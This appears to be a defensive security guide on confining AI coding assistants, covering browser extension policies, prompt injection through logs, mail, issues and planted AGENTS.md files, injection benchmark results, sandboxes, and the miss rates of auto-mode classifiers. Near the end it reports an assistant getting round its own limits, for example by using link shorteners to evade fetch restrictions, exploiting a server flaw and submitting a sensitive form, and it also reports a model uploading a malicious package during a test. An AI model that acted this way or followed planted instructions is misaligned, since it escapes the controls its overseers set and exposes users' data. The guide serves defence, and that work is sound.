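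| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost to the programmer | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension allowlist | Installing an unreviewed extension | A hostile update to an approved one | Waiting for approval | Try to install one unlisted and one listed extension |
| Sites blocked by company policy | Approved extensions reading or changing those sites | Every site missing from the list | The extension's features stop working there | Visit blocked and unblocked sites with a harmless extension that colours page borders |
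| Per-site access set by the user | An extension reading pages nobody asked it to read | Pages where the user turns it on | An extra click | Check that the border appears only after the click |
| Separate profile without work logins | Use of the sessions in the everyday profile | Accounts signed in to the new profile; files on the laptop | Switching windows and signing in again | Open every work site there and check that it refuses access |
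| Isolated browser with test accounts | Use of real accounts and the laptop's files | Test data and any network address it can reach | Maintaining test accounts; no view of live problems | Try to open a production site and a file from the laptop |

Durnas criticises manually maintained allowlists because they go out of date, and recommends using a live feed of known threats to block extensions. Aikido, which published the article, sells such a feed. A feed reacts faster than a person, but it is still a blocklist, so it stops only known threats. Most programmers need only a few browser extensions, so a short allowlist should be manageable, and a feed can supplement it.

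Chrome lets the user run an extension on click, on specific sites or on all sites, and Chrome Story's *How to Control Which Sites Chrome Extensions Access* (2026) recommends "on click" as the safest. This helps with a coupon finder that has no reason to read the log viewer, but it would do little against a mail assistant like Supersonic AI, because people would click it while reading their mail. Users can also change the setting back, whereas they can't undo a block in company policy, which also covers the debugging interface.

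A separate browser profile gives the most protection for the least work, but single sign-on can remove that protection. If the programmer logs in to the dashboard through the company's login page, the same session may also give access to the source code host and the cloud console without another password. The profile should use an account that can view the dashboard and nothing else.

An isolated browser runs in a container, in a virtual machine or on a remote computer. It is the best choice for testing changes to a billing page, since invented customers work as well as real ones, but developers can't use it to find out why a real customer's payment failed.

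### A policy for the billing programmer

A programmer who needs the assistant to view one dashboard could have an everyday browser profile without Claude and a second profile for Claude alone. Chrome's `ExtensionSettings` policy controls extensions in both. The simpler `ExtensionInstallBlocklist` and `ExtensionInstallAllowlist` policies block or allow extensions but can't limit the sites they reach.

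This policy for the everyday profile allows one extension, a page translator, and keeps it away from the four sensitive sites:

```json
{
  "ExtensionSettings": {
    "*": { "installation_mode": "blocked" },
    "TRANSLATOR_ID": {
      "installation_mode": "allowed",
      "blocked_permissions": [
        "cookies", "debugger", "nativeMessaging", "proxy"
      ],
      "runtime_blocked_hosts": [
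        "*://source.example.com",
        "*://cloud.example.com",
        "*://mail.example.com",
        "*://logs.example.com"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

An administrator would replace `TRANSLATOR_ID` with the string of letters at the end of the extension's address in the Chrome Web Store. If an update to the translator requires one of the blocked permissions, Chrome will not run it.

The profile for the assistant allows only Claude's extension and very few sites:

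```json
{
  "ExtensionSettings": {
    "*": { "installation_mode": "blocked" },
    "CLAUDE_ID": { "installation_mode": "allowed" }
  },
  "URLBlocklist": ["*"],
  "URLAllowlist": [
    "dashboard.example.com",
    "claude.ai",
    "accounts.google.com"
  ]
}
```

The last address lets the profile's own Google account sign in. That account should have no mailbox or shared files. `URLBlocklist` controls which pages the browser opens, but it doesn't replace a firewall, because an open page can still exchange data with other addresses.

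A policy set for the whole computer applies to every profile, so the administrator should attach these two policies to separate managed accounts. The administrator should also set `BrowserAddPersonEnabled` and `BrowserGuestModeEnabled` to false on the computer so that the programmer cannot open a new profile that neither policy covers. Other browsers need equivalent policies, and built-in assistants have separate switches, such as `GeminiSettings` in Chrome.

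Anthropic's organisation settings add a second list of permitted sites, which applies to the extension and to the desktop app's browser. Anthropic describes a single list for the whole organisation, so the list may have to include sites that other teams need. The Chrome policy restricts this programmer to fewer sites. Anthropic's `forceLoginOrgUUID` policy stops people from using the extension with a personal Claude account, to which the company's list would not apply.

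Chrome's `chrome://policy` page shows whether the policies have arrived and contain errors. The administrator should then sit down at the programmer's laptop and try the things that matter:

1. Install an unlisted extension in each profile. Chrome should refuse both times.
2. In the assistant's profile, ask Claude to open the dashboard, which should work, and then the source host, which should not.
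3. Temporarily allow the source host there. It should ask for a password, and if it opens without one, single sign-on is connecting the two profiles.
4. Start a browser task from Claude Code and see which profile it uses.

If an administrator finds a hostile extension during these checks, removing it is not enough, because its operator may already have copied session cookies. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) recommends cancelling the affected users' browser sessions and OAuth tokens, which forces them to sign in again.

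## Limiting what instructions hidden in logs, mail and web pages can do

Outsiders can put hostile instructions in error logs, emails and issue trackers as well as web pages, and approved connectors fetch text from these sources every day. A company can't keep out all such instructions, so it has to limit what happens when the assistant follows some of them.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

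Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that mix a visitor's text into a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. This separation isn't possible with a language model because it receives everything in one sequence.

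Training makes a model less likely to follow a hidden instruction but doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore it, so the same instruction may fail on one attempt and work on the next.

An assistant that ignored all instructions in fetched material would fail at some tasks programmers give it. A project's README file usually gives the command that installs the project, and a programmer who asks the assistant to set the project up wants it to run that command. A hostile install command can look exactly the same. To tell them apart, the assistant would need to know who wrote the text and whether that person is allowed to give it instructions, and it can't establish either from the text alone.

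### How outsiders get their text in front of the assistant

Error logs often include part of the request that failed. If the billing service has a public payment form, anyone can put a sentence in the company's log by typing it into the name field and causing an error. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) lists pasted logs as a route for prompt injection into Google's Gemini CLI, although the paper's experiments did not include one. Programs can reduce the risk by logging a record number instead of the visitor's text.

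**Mail** is even easier to plant instructions in, because an attacker only has to send a message. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in Cursor that let an attacker use one unread message to take over an assistant while it summarised an inbox or a public Slack channel.

Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public repository. In a 2025 case that Willison describes, researchers showed that GitHub's own connector could read a stranger's issue, fetch information from the owner's private repositories and publish it in a pull request (a proposed code change). The connector had permission for each step, and nothing checked whether it was about to make private data public.

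**Project instruction files** tell the assistant how to work in a folder. `AGENTS.md` is a common name for them, and Codex and Cursor both read it. Claude Code has its own `CLAUDE.md`, but since September it has read `AGENTS.md` when there is no `CLAUDE.md`, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

The best documented attack through such a file came to light in October 2026. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the company's monitoring software stopped a coding assistant on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder, where someone had started the assistant. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes. Nobody at the customer had put it there, and Forever could not find out how it arrived, but its researchers showed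 that a web page can save a file to that folder without asking the user.

*A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) reports that, in tests on an isolated machine, Codex followed the planted file in over 90% of attempts and Claude Code in about half. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI assistants and benefits from alarming numbers, also says that about half of its customers run an assistant in Downloads. Each customer is a company, so one employee doing this may be enough for the company to be counted. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) gives a more concrete figure from the same research, over 1,300 Claude Code sessions started in that folder.

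OpenAI and Anthropic should add a check to their assistants, even though Forever argues that they have nothing to patch because the assistants are supposed to follow instruction files. Operating systems already make users approve a program from the internet before it runs, and an assistant could ask for the same approval before following an instruction file that a browser had saved. Until assistants do this, programmers should start them only in project folders.

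A hostile instruction file can also arrive with code. Forkast describes a June 2026 attack in which someone used a contributor's account to add settings and rule files for several assistants to a real Microsoft repository, all of them leading to one program that stole credentials. In an experiment by NVIDIA, a compromised code library wrote its own `AGENTS.md` with instructions for Codex to slow the program down and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk, since a compromised library can already run code. That is mostly right, but the assistant's change would remain in the company's source code after someone removed the library.

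The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* shows that just asking an assistant to check an outside library can let instructions in the library's files run code on the reviewer's machine. Anyone who uses an assistant to vet skills or plugins should therefore do it on a machine without company credentials.

### Tests of seven development tools

Huang and colleagues compared seven AI tools in November 2025 by linking each one to a hostile connector. The connector's tool descriptions, which explain to the model what each tool does, contained hidden instructions. The researchers then made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. "Unsafe" means the attack finished undetected, and "partial" means it ran with warnings or limits.

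| Tool | Read secret files | Record use of other tools | Create a misleading link | Download and run a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
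| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Cursor clearly did worst. The order of the others is much less certain, because each table cell gives a verdict rather than a success rate. Huang and colleagues rank Cline among the two most secure tools even though it ran a remote script that Claude Code and Gemini CLI refused to run. The script test is also weaker evidence about hidden instructions, because Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed".

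The comparison reflects differences between models as well as tools. Several tools used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of the "safe" results came from that model refusing, while Cursor used its default mix of models. Switching models within the same tool could change the result. The tests did not cover Codex or Copilot, and the versions tested are now a year old.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested poisoned rule files with a framework called AIShellJack and found similar success rates across programming languages and underlying models. Removing the assistant's terminal access did not fully stop the attacks, because the assistant could write hostile code into a source file that the programmer would run later. Newer models have probably made those success rates obsolete, but attacks through source files still work in principle.

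### The newest results for coding

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has the most detailed recent figures. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. It later built a stronger attacker with longer training and more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both attackers with and without its probes, which are classifiers that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

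| Model, with extended thinking | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

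The percentages are successful attempts, and the numbers in brackets are scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 without probes rose from under 3% to 91% when Gray Swan changed the attacker. Seven months earlier, VentureBeat had reported a 0% success rate over 200 coding attempts against Claude Opus 4.6. A low rate may therefore mean only that the test used a weak attacker.

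As in the browser tests, an older model answered many of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker succeeded only on requests the older model answered, and never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier may have sent the most dangerous requests to the older model.

Anthropic calls its assumptions about the stronger attacker highly permissive, since real attackers don't know the exact task and can't usually try 200 times unnoticed. On a broader Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1's rate for coding was only 0.3% after 15 attempts. Real rates are probably well below those in the table, but attackers can prepare by buying Claude Code and practising on a popular open-source project. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reported.

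### Why a low rate per attempt can still be high

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a planted instruction succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company could reach a thousand attempts without noticing. A single line planted in a log gets that many if 50 programmers each ask an assistant about the log 20 times.

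Real attempts aren't independent, so this formula usually gives too high an answer. Against Opus 5 with probes, the older attacker succeeded in 0.39% of attempts. The formula predicts that it would break about 54% of scenarios within 200 attempts, but it broke 11 of 40, or 28%. Its successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, while almost every attempt failed in some others.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* provides another check on the formula, using results from a late-2025 model. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts higher rates for ten and a hundred attempts, 38% and 99%, but a hundred attempts were still more likely than not to succeed. A company comparing products should ask for the success rate after many attempts and what kind of attacker the test used.

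### The combination rule

Some injections will succeed, so it is more useful to consider what a successful one could do. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them prevents the theft.

Meta's security researchers turned this into a "Rule of Two". According to AgentWiki's summary, an assistant may have at most two of these properties in one session, and must not work autonomously if it needs all three. It helps to count the ability to change data along with the ability to send it, because a hidden instruction might make the assistant delete code instead of stealing it.

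The billing programmer's assistant is connected to the browser, mail, the error log and the source host. All four can read private data, and all four bring in outsiders' text, assuming that the source host holds issues or libraries from outside the company. All except the error log, which is read-only, can also send or change something. An attack route consists of one connection that brings the instruction in, one that reads the data and one that sends or changes something. The same connection can do more than one of these jobs, so there are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 routes.

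| Setting | Bring in outsiders' text | Read private data | Can send or change | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As installed | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| Browser off | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Browser off, mail read-only | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Browser off, mail and source host read-only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last row holds only if the assistant's shell can't reach the network, since a shell command could otherwise send data without any connector. The count also leaves out the formatter and the start-up hook, which run their own code and could do harm without the model following any hidden instructions.

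Some routes are much easier to use than others, so cutting the routes from 48 to nine does not necessarily make the setup five times safer. The count is useful mainly for finding the connection to restrict next. All nine remaining routes end at the source host, so one good check there covers them all.

Sending can be hard to recognise. In Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, several leaks went through features that looked harmless:

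- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could mail the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could load an outside image, and the image's address could carry data to an attacker.
- Claude's chat app could open only web addresses from the user, from search results or from pages it had already fetched. A hostile site could offer a choice of links and learn a user's name from the ones Claude opened. Anthropic has since stopped the app from following links in fetched pages.
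- Claude Cowork restricted outgoing traffic to a list of approved addresses, but one of them was Anthropic's own file service, where an attacker could also have an account.

A browser that can only read pages still counts as able to send data out, as does any editor that displays outside images in the assistant's answers.

The zero in the table covers only what the assistant can do through its connections during the session. The assistant can still write hostile code into the local copy of the billing service, as in the AIShellJack tests, and the programmer may then push that code, so someone has to read the change before it leaves the laptop.

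The Rule of Two also has a gap. An assistant that reads strangers' issues and can delete a test database has only two of the rule's three properties if the database holds nothing private. Under the rule, it could work unsupervised, yet an instruction hidden in an issue could still make it delete the database and destroy a week's work.

### Filters and model training

Filters stop many attacks. In the coding tests above, Anthropic's probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 91% to 18% against Opus 5, but only from 19% to 16% against Sonnet 5.

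Claude Code's auto mode combines these probes with its classifier for risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 injection scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automatic review, succeeded 5.83% of the time. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its review shortly before Anthropic published.

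Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, while two configurations of another version succeeded in three of five and four of five. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the code Claude Code ran looked ordinary but loaded a hostile file from a downloaded archive. The classifier had not checked what the code would load.

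Rehberger's fifteen runs show that zero successes in 720 attempts did not mean auto mode was secure, though he says they are too few to estimate a general success rate. The 720 attempts used existing attacks, whereas Rehberger designed his specifically for this product, as a serious attacker would.

Going back to manual approval would be worse than using auto mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have been less careful than usual, but Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts.

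Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but he objects that stopping 99% of attacks is not enough, because attackers keep looking until they find the 1% that works. He also doubts that any classifier could recognise a hostile package when a project's notes tell the assistant to install it before running the tests, since real projects routinely give such instructions.

Training has also made models better at resisting hidden instructions, though newer or more capable models aren't always safer. For example, Sonnet 5 resisted the stronger attacker far better than Opus 5 did. A company should choose a resistant model and turn on the filters, but still limit the assistant's access because both will sometimes fail.

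### Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Another approach is to stop the model that chooses the actions from reading untrusted text at all. Suppose the billing programmer asks which line of code caused last night's payment error. A separating design could handle the request like this:

1. The planning model sees only the programmer's request. It writes a plan to get the latest payment error, find the file and line it names, and show that code.
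2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the log and fills in a form with a file name, a line number and one of ten error types.
3. An ordinary program checks the form. It rejects a file outside the billing repository or an error type that isn't on the list.
4. The program carries out the plan with those values. The planning model never sees the log.

A hidden instruction could still make the second model name the wrong file, but it couldn't add a step, such as sending mail, to the plan.

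A related method, information-flow control, labels each piece of data with its origin and uses fixed rules to decide where it may go. One rule might be that text from the log can never determine the recipient of a message. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that works this way. Microsoft also uses "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Spotlighting is easier to add, but the model can ignore the marks, whereas it can't override information-flow rules because an ordinary program enforces them.

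These designs are the strongest protection when the task fits them, but much of programming doesn't. An assistant looking for a bug can't write the whole plan before it has read anything, because it forms a theory from the error and revises it as it opens files. Willison adds that such designs help people who build applications, but not users who combine connectors themselves.

A company can still get part of the benefit by using two sessions, one that reads the log and the mail but has no access to the source code, and another that can change code but does not read the log or the mail. The programmer copies only a file name and a line number from the first session to the second, because the whole error message could contain the hostile text.

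### Whether the rule removes too much useful work

The obvious objection to the combination rule is that it forbids the work programmers bought the assistant to do. Fixing a reported bug involves all three properties, because the assistant must read a stranger's issue, open private code and publish a change. If any one is removed, it can't finish the job. The loss matters most for long tasks that run overnight. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its company plans complete about 25% more pull requests, although early adopters may be more productive anyway.

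Removing the assistant's ability to send data out usually limits its usefulness the least. It can still read the issue, find the bug, write the fix and test it on the laptop, and the programmer pushes the result. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison noted in June 2026, applies the same idea. It limits outgoing requests with fixed rules rather than trying to detect injections. OpenAI's head of security says that the mode removes some functionality and isn't meant for everyone.

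Meta's rule also allows all three properties under human supervision, but supervision can work badly. In the study of approvals, testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, though. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. One review of the finished change before it leaves the laptop is therefore likely to catch more problems than a hundred permission requests during the work.

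Filters may well be enough to replace the rule for an open-source project on a machine without company credentials, because an attacker would gain little. After Rehberger's result, it is hard to say the same for a laptop that can reach customer data. Some people think filters have already made the rule unnecessary, and an Anthropic employee joked that the company should have titled its auto mode article "defeating the lethal trifecta", but Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

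For everyday work, the billing programmer can keep the browser off and leave mail and the source host read-only. When a task needs the assistant to push code, they can start a new session with write access to one repository and no mail or log connector. An issue in that repository could still contain a hostile instruction, so the programmer reads the change before approving the push.

An administrator can test these limits by openly asking the assistant to send a test message and push a harmless change. Both should fail because the connector lacks permission. If the assistant declines to try, the administrator has tested only the model's judgement and still doesn't know whether the limit exists.

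## Confining the assistant and its add-ons on the developer's machine

Making the mail and code-hosting connectors read-only achieves little while a shell command can still open a private file and send it to any address. A sandbox blocks both actions, and the operating system enforces it regardless of the model's output.

### How a sandbox limits a command

Suppose Claude Code runs the billing service's tests, and a library the tests load contains hostile code. That code looks for cloud keys in the programmer's home folder and tries to upload them.

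A sandbox restricts the test command and every program it starts. When the hostile code tries to open a key file, the operating system checks the path against the sandbox's rules and refuses. The upload fails because the command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic only to a list of permitted hosts.

A sandbox needs to limit both network and file access, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the feature. Without network limits, hostile code could send out any key it managed to read. It could also escape the sandbox by changing files that other programs rely on if its file access were not limited.

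The default settings protect less than people may expect. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once enabled, it restricts writing to the project folder and a temporary folder, but commands can still read almost the whole computer, including credential files. It doesn't run on native Windows. Codex is stricter about network access, which is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

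Claude Code may also ask to rerun a command outside its sandbox if the command fails inside. In manual mode the programmer sees a prompt, and in auto mode a classifier decides. But if the programmer has created a rule that always allows that command, the rule also allows the second attempt, without a prompt.

An administrator can close these gaps with three managed settings. `sandbox.enabled` turns the sandbox on, `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` prevents Claude Code from starting without it, and setting `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox.

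### Which add-ons each boundary covers

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Hooks, local connectors and mods (plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code) run outside it with the programmer's full access. Claude's file tools follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox rule that hides a key file from shell commands doesn't hide it from Claude's file-reading tool.

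Codex has a similar limitation. OpenAI's *Permissions* says its profiles limit the local commands that Codex runs, which is consistent with Bolin's earlier statement that connectors have to enforce their own limits.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists several wider boundaries. The sandbox runtime, a separate program, puts all of Claude Code inside the same kind of sandbox. The other options run the assistant in a container, a virtual machine or a remote workspace.

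| Boundary | Add-ons inside it | Add-ons outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | None, except scripts that the assistant runs as shell commands | Hooks, local connectors, editor extensions, browser extensions |
| Sandbox runtime | Hooks, local connectors and skill scripts | Editor extensions, browser extensions |
| Container | The same, plus editor extensions that the editor runs in the container | Editor extensions that stay on the laptop, browser extensions |
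| Virtual machine | Everything installed in it, including an editor or browser | Anything still installed on the laptop |
| Remote workspace | Hooks, local connectors and editor extensions that run there | Editor and browser extensions on the laptop |

None of these boundaries confines the server behind a remote connector. At most, they stop the assistant from contacting it, and sometimes they can't do that. OpenAI says that some connectors in its remote workspaces connect from the customer's environment and others from OpenAI's own service. A firewall around the workspace has no effect on the second group.

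A virtual machine gives the strongest separation because it has its own kernel, the core of the operating system. A container shares the host machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let hostile code out. For most programmers, the choice between the two matters less than which files they share with the environment. A virtual machine that can read the whole home folder protects the keys in it less well than a container that can read only one project.

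Editor extensions are a good reason to choose a container or something stronger, because VS Code has no permission model for restricting individual extensions. The billing programmer's formatter works just as well in a container, where it can access very little beyond the project.

The wider boundaries are harder to enforce because the built-in sandbox is the only one that Claude Code itself can require. A team can put a container's settings in its repository, but a programmer can still start the assistant outside the container unless the company's device-management software prevents it.

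Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Docker and most database drivers, for example, don't work inside the built-in sandbox. The quickest fix is to exempt the command from the sandbox, but it then runs with the programmer's full access. Claude may also be able to edit the files that an exempted command reads, so a broad exemption can let it bypass the sandbox.

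### A policy for one project

The billing programmer keeps both repositories in one folder and works on a Linux laptop. This policy for the sandbox runtime makes that folder writable, hides the usual key files and permits three network hosts:

```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "denyRead": [
      "~/.ssh", "~/.aws", "~/.kube",
      "~/.config/gh", "~/.config/gcloud"
    ],
    "allowWrite": [
      "~/work/billing",
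      "~/.claude", "~/.claude.json", "/tmp"
    ],
    "denyWrite": [
      "~/.claude/settings.json",
      "~/.claude/plugins", "~/.claude/skills"
    ]
  },
  "network": {
    "allowedDomains": [
      "api.anthropic.com",
      "source.example.com",
      "registry.npmjs.org"
    ],
    "deniedDomains": []
  }
}
```

The first host runs the model, the second holds the company's source code, and the third is the public registry where the tests download JavaScript libraries. This policy assumes that the programmer uses an API key, because signing in with a Claude subscription would need two more hosts.

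Besides the project, Claude Code has to write to its own folder, a temporary folder and its settings file, `~/.claude.json`, which can define connectors. A hijacked session could add a connector that runs without limits the next time someone starts Claude Code outside the runtime. The programmer should therefore always start Claude Code through the runtime and check the settings file after any unattended work.

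The list of key files is a blocklist, so it misses any key stored somewhere else, most likely in the project folder. OpenAI's example profile for Codex deals with keys in that folder by blocking every file whose name ends in `.env`, where programmers often keep them. A container that includes only the project folder doesn't need a blocklist to protect keys elsewhere on the machine.

The next table compares this policy with the built-in sandbox, assuming that an administrator gives both the same file and network limits.

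| Route | Built-in sandbox | Sandbox runtime |
|---|---|---|
| A test library reads a cloud key | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude's file tool reads the key | Depends on separate permission rules | Blocked |
| The start-up hook reads the key | Possible | Blocked |
| The mail or error-log connector fetches text | Possible | Blocked, because its host isn't listed |
| The source-host connector changes code | Possible, within its token's limits | Possible, within its token's limits |
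| The formatter reads the key | Possible | Possible |
| A browser extension reads the source host's pages | Possible | Possible |
| A test library sends code to an unlisted host | Blocked | Blocked |
| A test library sends code to a listed host | Possible | Possible |

The policy suits the separate session for changing code, which has no mail or log connector anyway. The formatter needs the container, and the browser needs the browser policy.

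For long-term use, a container would probably suit the billing programmer better than the runtime, which Anthropic still labels a beta research preview. The container can hold a test database as well as the formatter, and its firewall can allow connections to the same three hosts.

### When a permitted host accepts uploads

The gap in the last row of the table is the hardest to close. Anyone with an account can publish a package to the public JavaScript registry, so hostile code inside the boundary could upload the billing source there under an attacker's account. The proxy would detect only a connection to a permitted host.

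The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, during a security test that Anthropic believed was cut off from the internet.

The company can replace the public registry with its own mirror, a server that holds copies of approved libraries and refuses uploads from programmers' machines. The tests still get their libraries, and the list of hosts stays the same length. If the project needs code from a public host such as github.com, where anyone can also create an account, the company can mirror that code too.

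The list must still include Anthropic's own address, because the assistant can't work without it. An attacker may have an account there too, as the Claude Cowork case showed. The built-in proxy can't distinguish the attacker's account from the company's because it doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. It also relies on the host name that the program gives it, and Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to exploit this to reach hosts outside the list.

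A company with very sensitive code can run its own proxy that decrypts the traffic. The proxy could allow downloads from a host while refusing uploads, or reject any request to Anthropic that doesn't use the company's key. Every prompt and credential sent through the proxy would be readable on it, so it would need careful protection. For most companies, a read-only mirror is the better first step.

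No sandbox changes what the assistant sends to its provider during normal work.

### Approval prompts and automatic approval

An approval prompt lets the user decide whether an action may run, while a sandbox limits what the action can reach when it runs. OpenAI makes these separate settings in Codex, so a user can turn off prompts inside a tight sandbox or keep prompts on with no sandbox.

Approval can stop some mistakes that a sandbox would allow. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the request. A sandbox that permitted the cloud provider's address would have let it through, because only the role was wrong.

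The 97% approval rate and the study with paid testers suggest that human approval is a weak control in practice. Anthropic also reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off. Nearly half of active terminal users had created a rule that always allows some shell commands. Most of those rules covered a language interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything, so they were little different from allowing every command.

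Sandboxing can reduce the number of permission prompts because an action that can't do much harm doesn't need one. Anthropic found that it cut prompts by 84% in internal use, according to Inventive HQ. The figure doesn't show whether people looked more carefully at the prompts that remained, which would be the main security benefit.

OpenAI further reduces the number of approval requests people must answer by having a second AI agent review those that remain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this agent approves or denies actions that cross the sandbox boundary, while the file and network limits stay the same. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it sees. That approval rate is little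 evidence of safety unless we also know how many of the requests were dangerous.

Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions whether or not the sandbox is on. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Several tests have measured how often auto mode's classifier misses actions it should block. Resilient Cyber reports Anthropic's early figures, Anthropic published newer ones in August, and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test from the spring.

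| Test | Share missed | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early benchmark | 17% | Real cases in which Claude went beyond its task |
| Anthropic's study with paid testers | 11% | Clearly dangerous commands |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% | Synthetic attacks designed to find weaknesses |
| Outside stress test | 81% | Risky actions in 128 scenarios with ambiguous permissions |

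These figures don't show a trend because each test used different actions. The 81% is high partly because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, and partly because Claude made many of the risky changes through file edits, which the classifier did not review. The test also came before the August improvements. It still suggests that the classifier handles obviously destructive commands much better than actions whose risk depends on what the programmer meant to allow.

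Auto mode seems to raise few false alarms. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of real actions in the early benchmark, so there is little reason to switch it off to save time.

Codex also always asks for approval before a connector call that the connector itself labels as destructive. This helps when calls are labeled correctly, but the author of a malicious connector can leave the label off, and the author of a legitimate one can forget to add it.

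The billing programmer should keep auto mode on inside the sandbox or container. OpenAI lets its own staff's Codex sessions reach expected hosts, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Refusing unfamiliar hosts outright is safer for a project that needs only three hosts, because a new one should be rare enough to justify asking an administrator.

### Limits that depend on the model's compliance

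Some limits work only if the model follows them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude bypassed such limits. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

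Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems. A company therefore can't use the report to estimate how often to expect this behaviour. But it shows that an assistant may treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task, even when no attacker has told it to.

Claude found a form of request that the fetch tool's limit didn't cover. If the limit was meant to keep Claude away from certain hosts, a firewall outside the assistant would have been more reliable, because it would check the connections to both the shortener and the final page. As part of its response, Anthropic set a firm limit of this kind by cutting off live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

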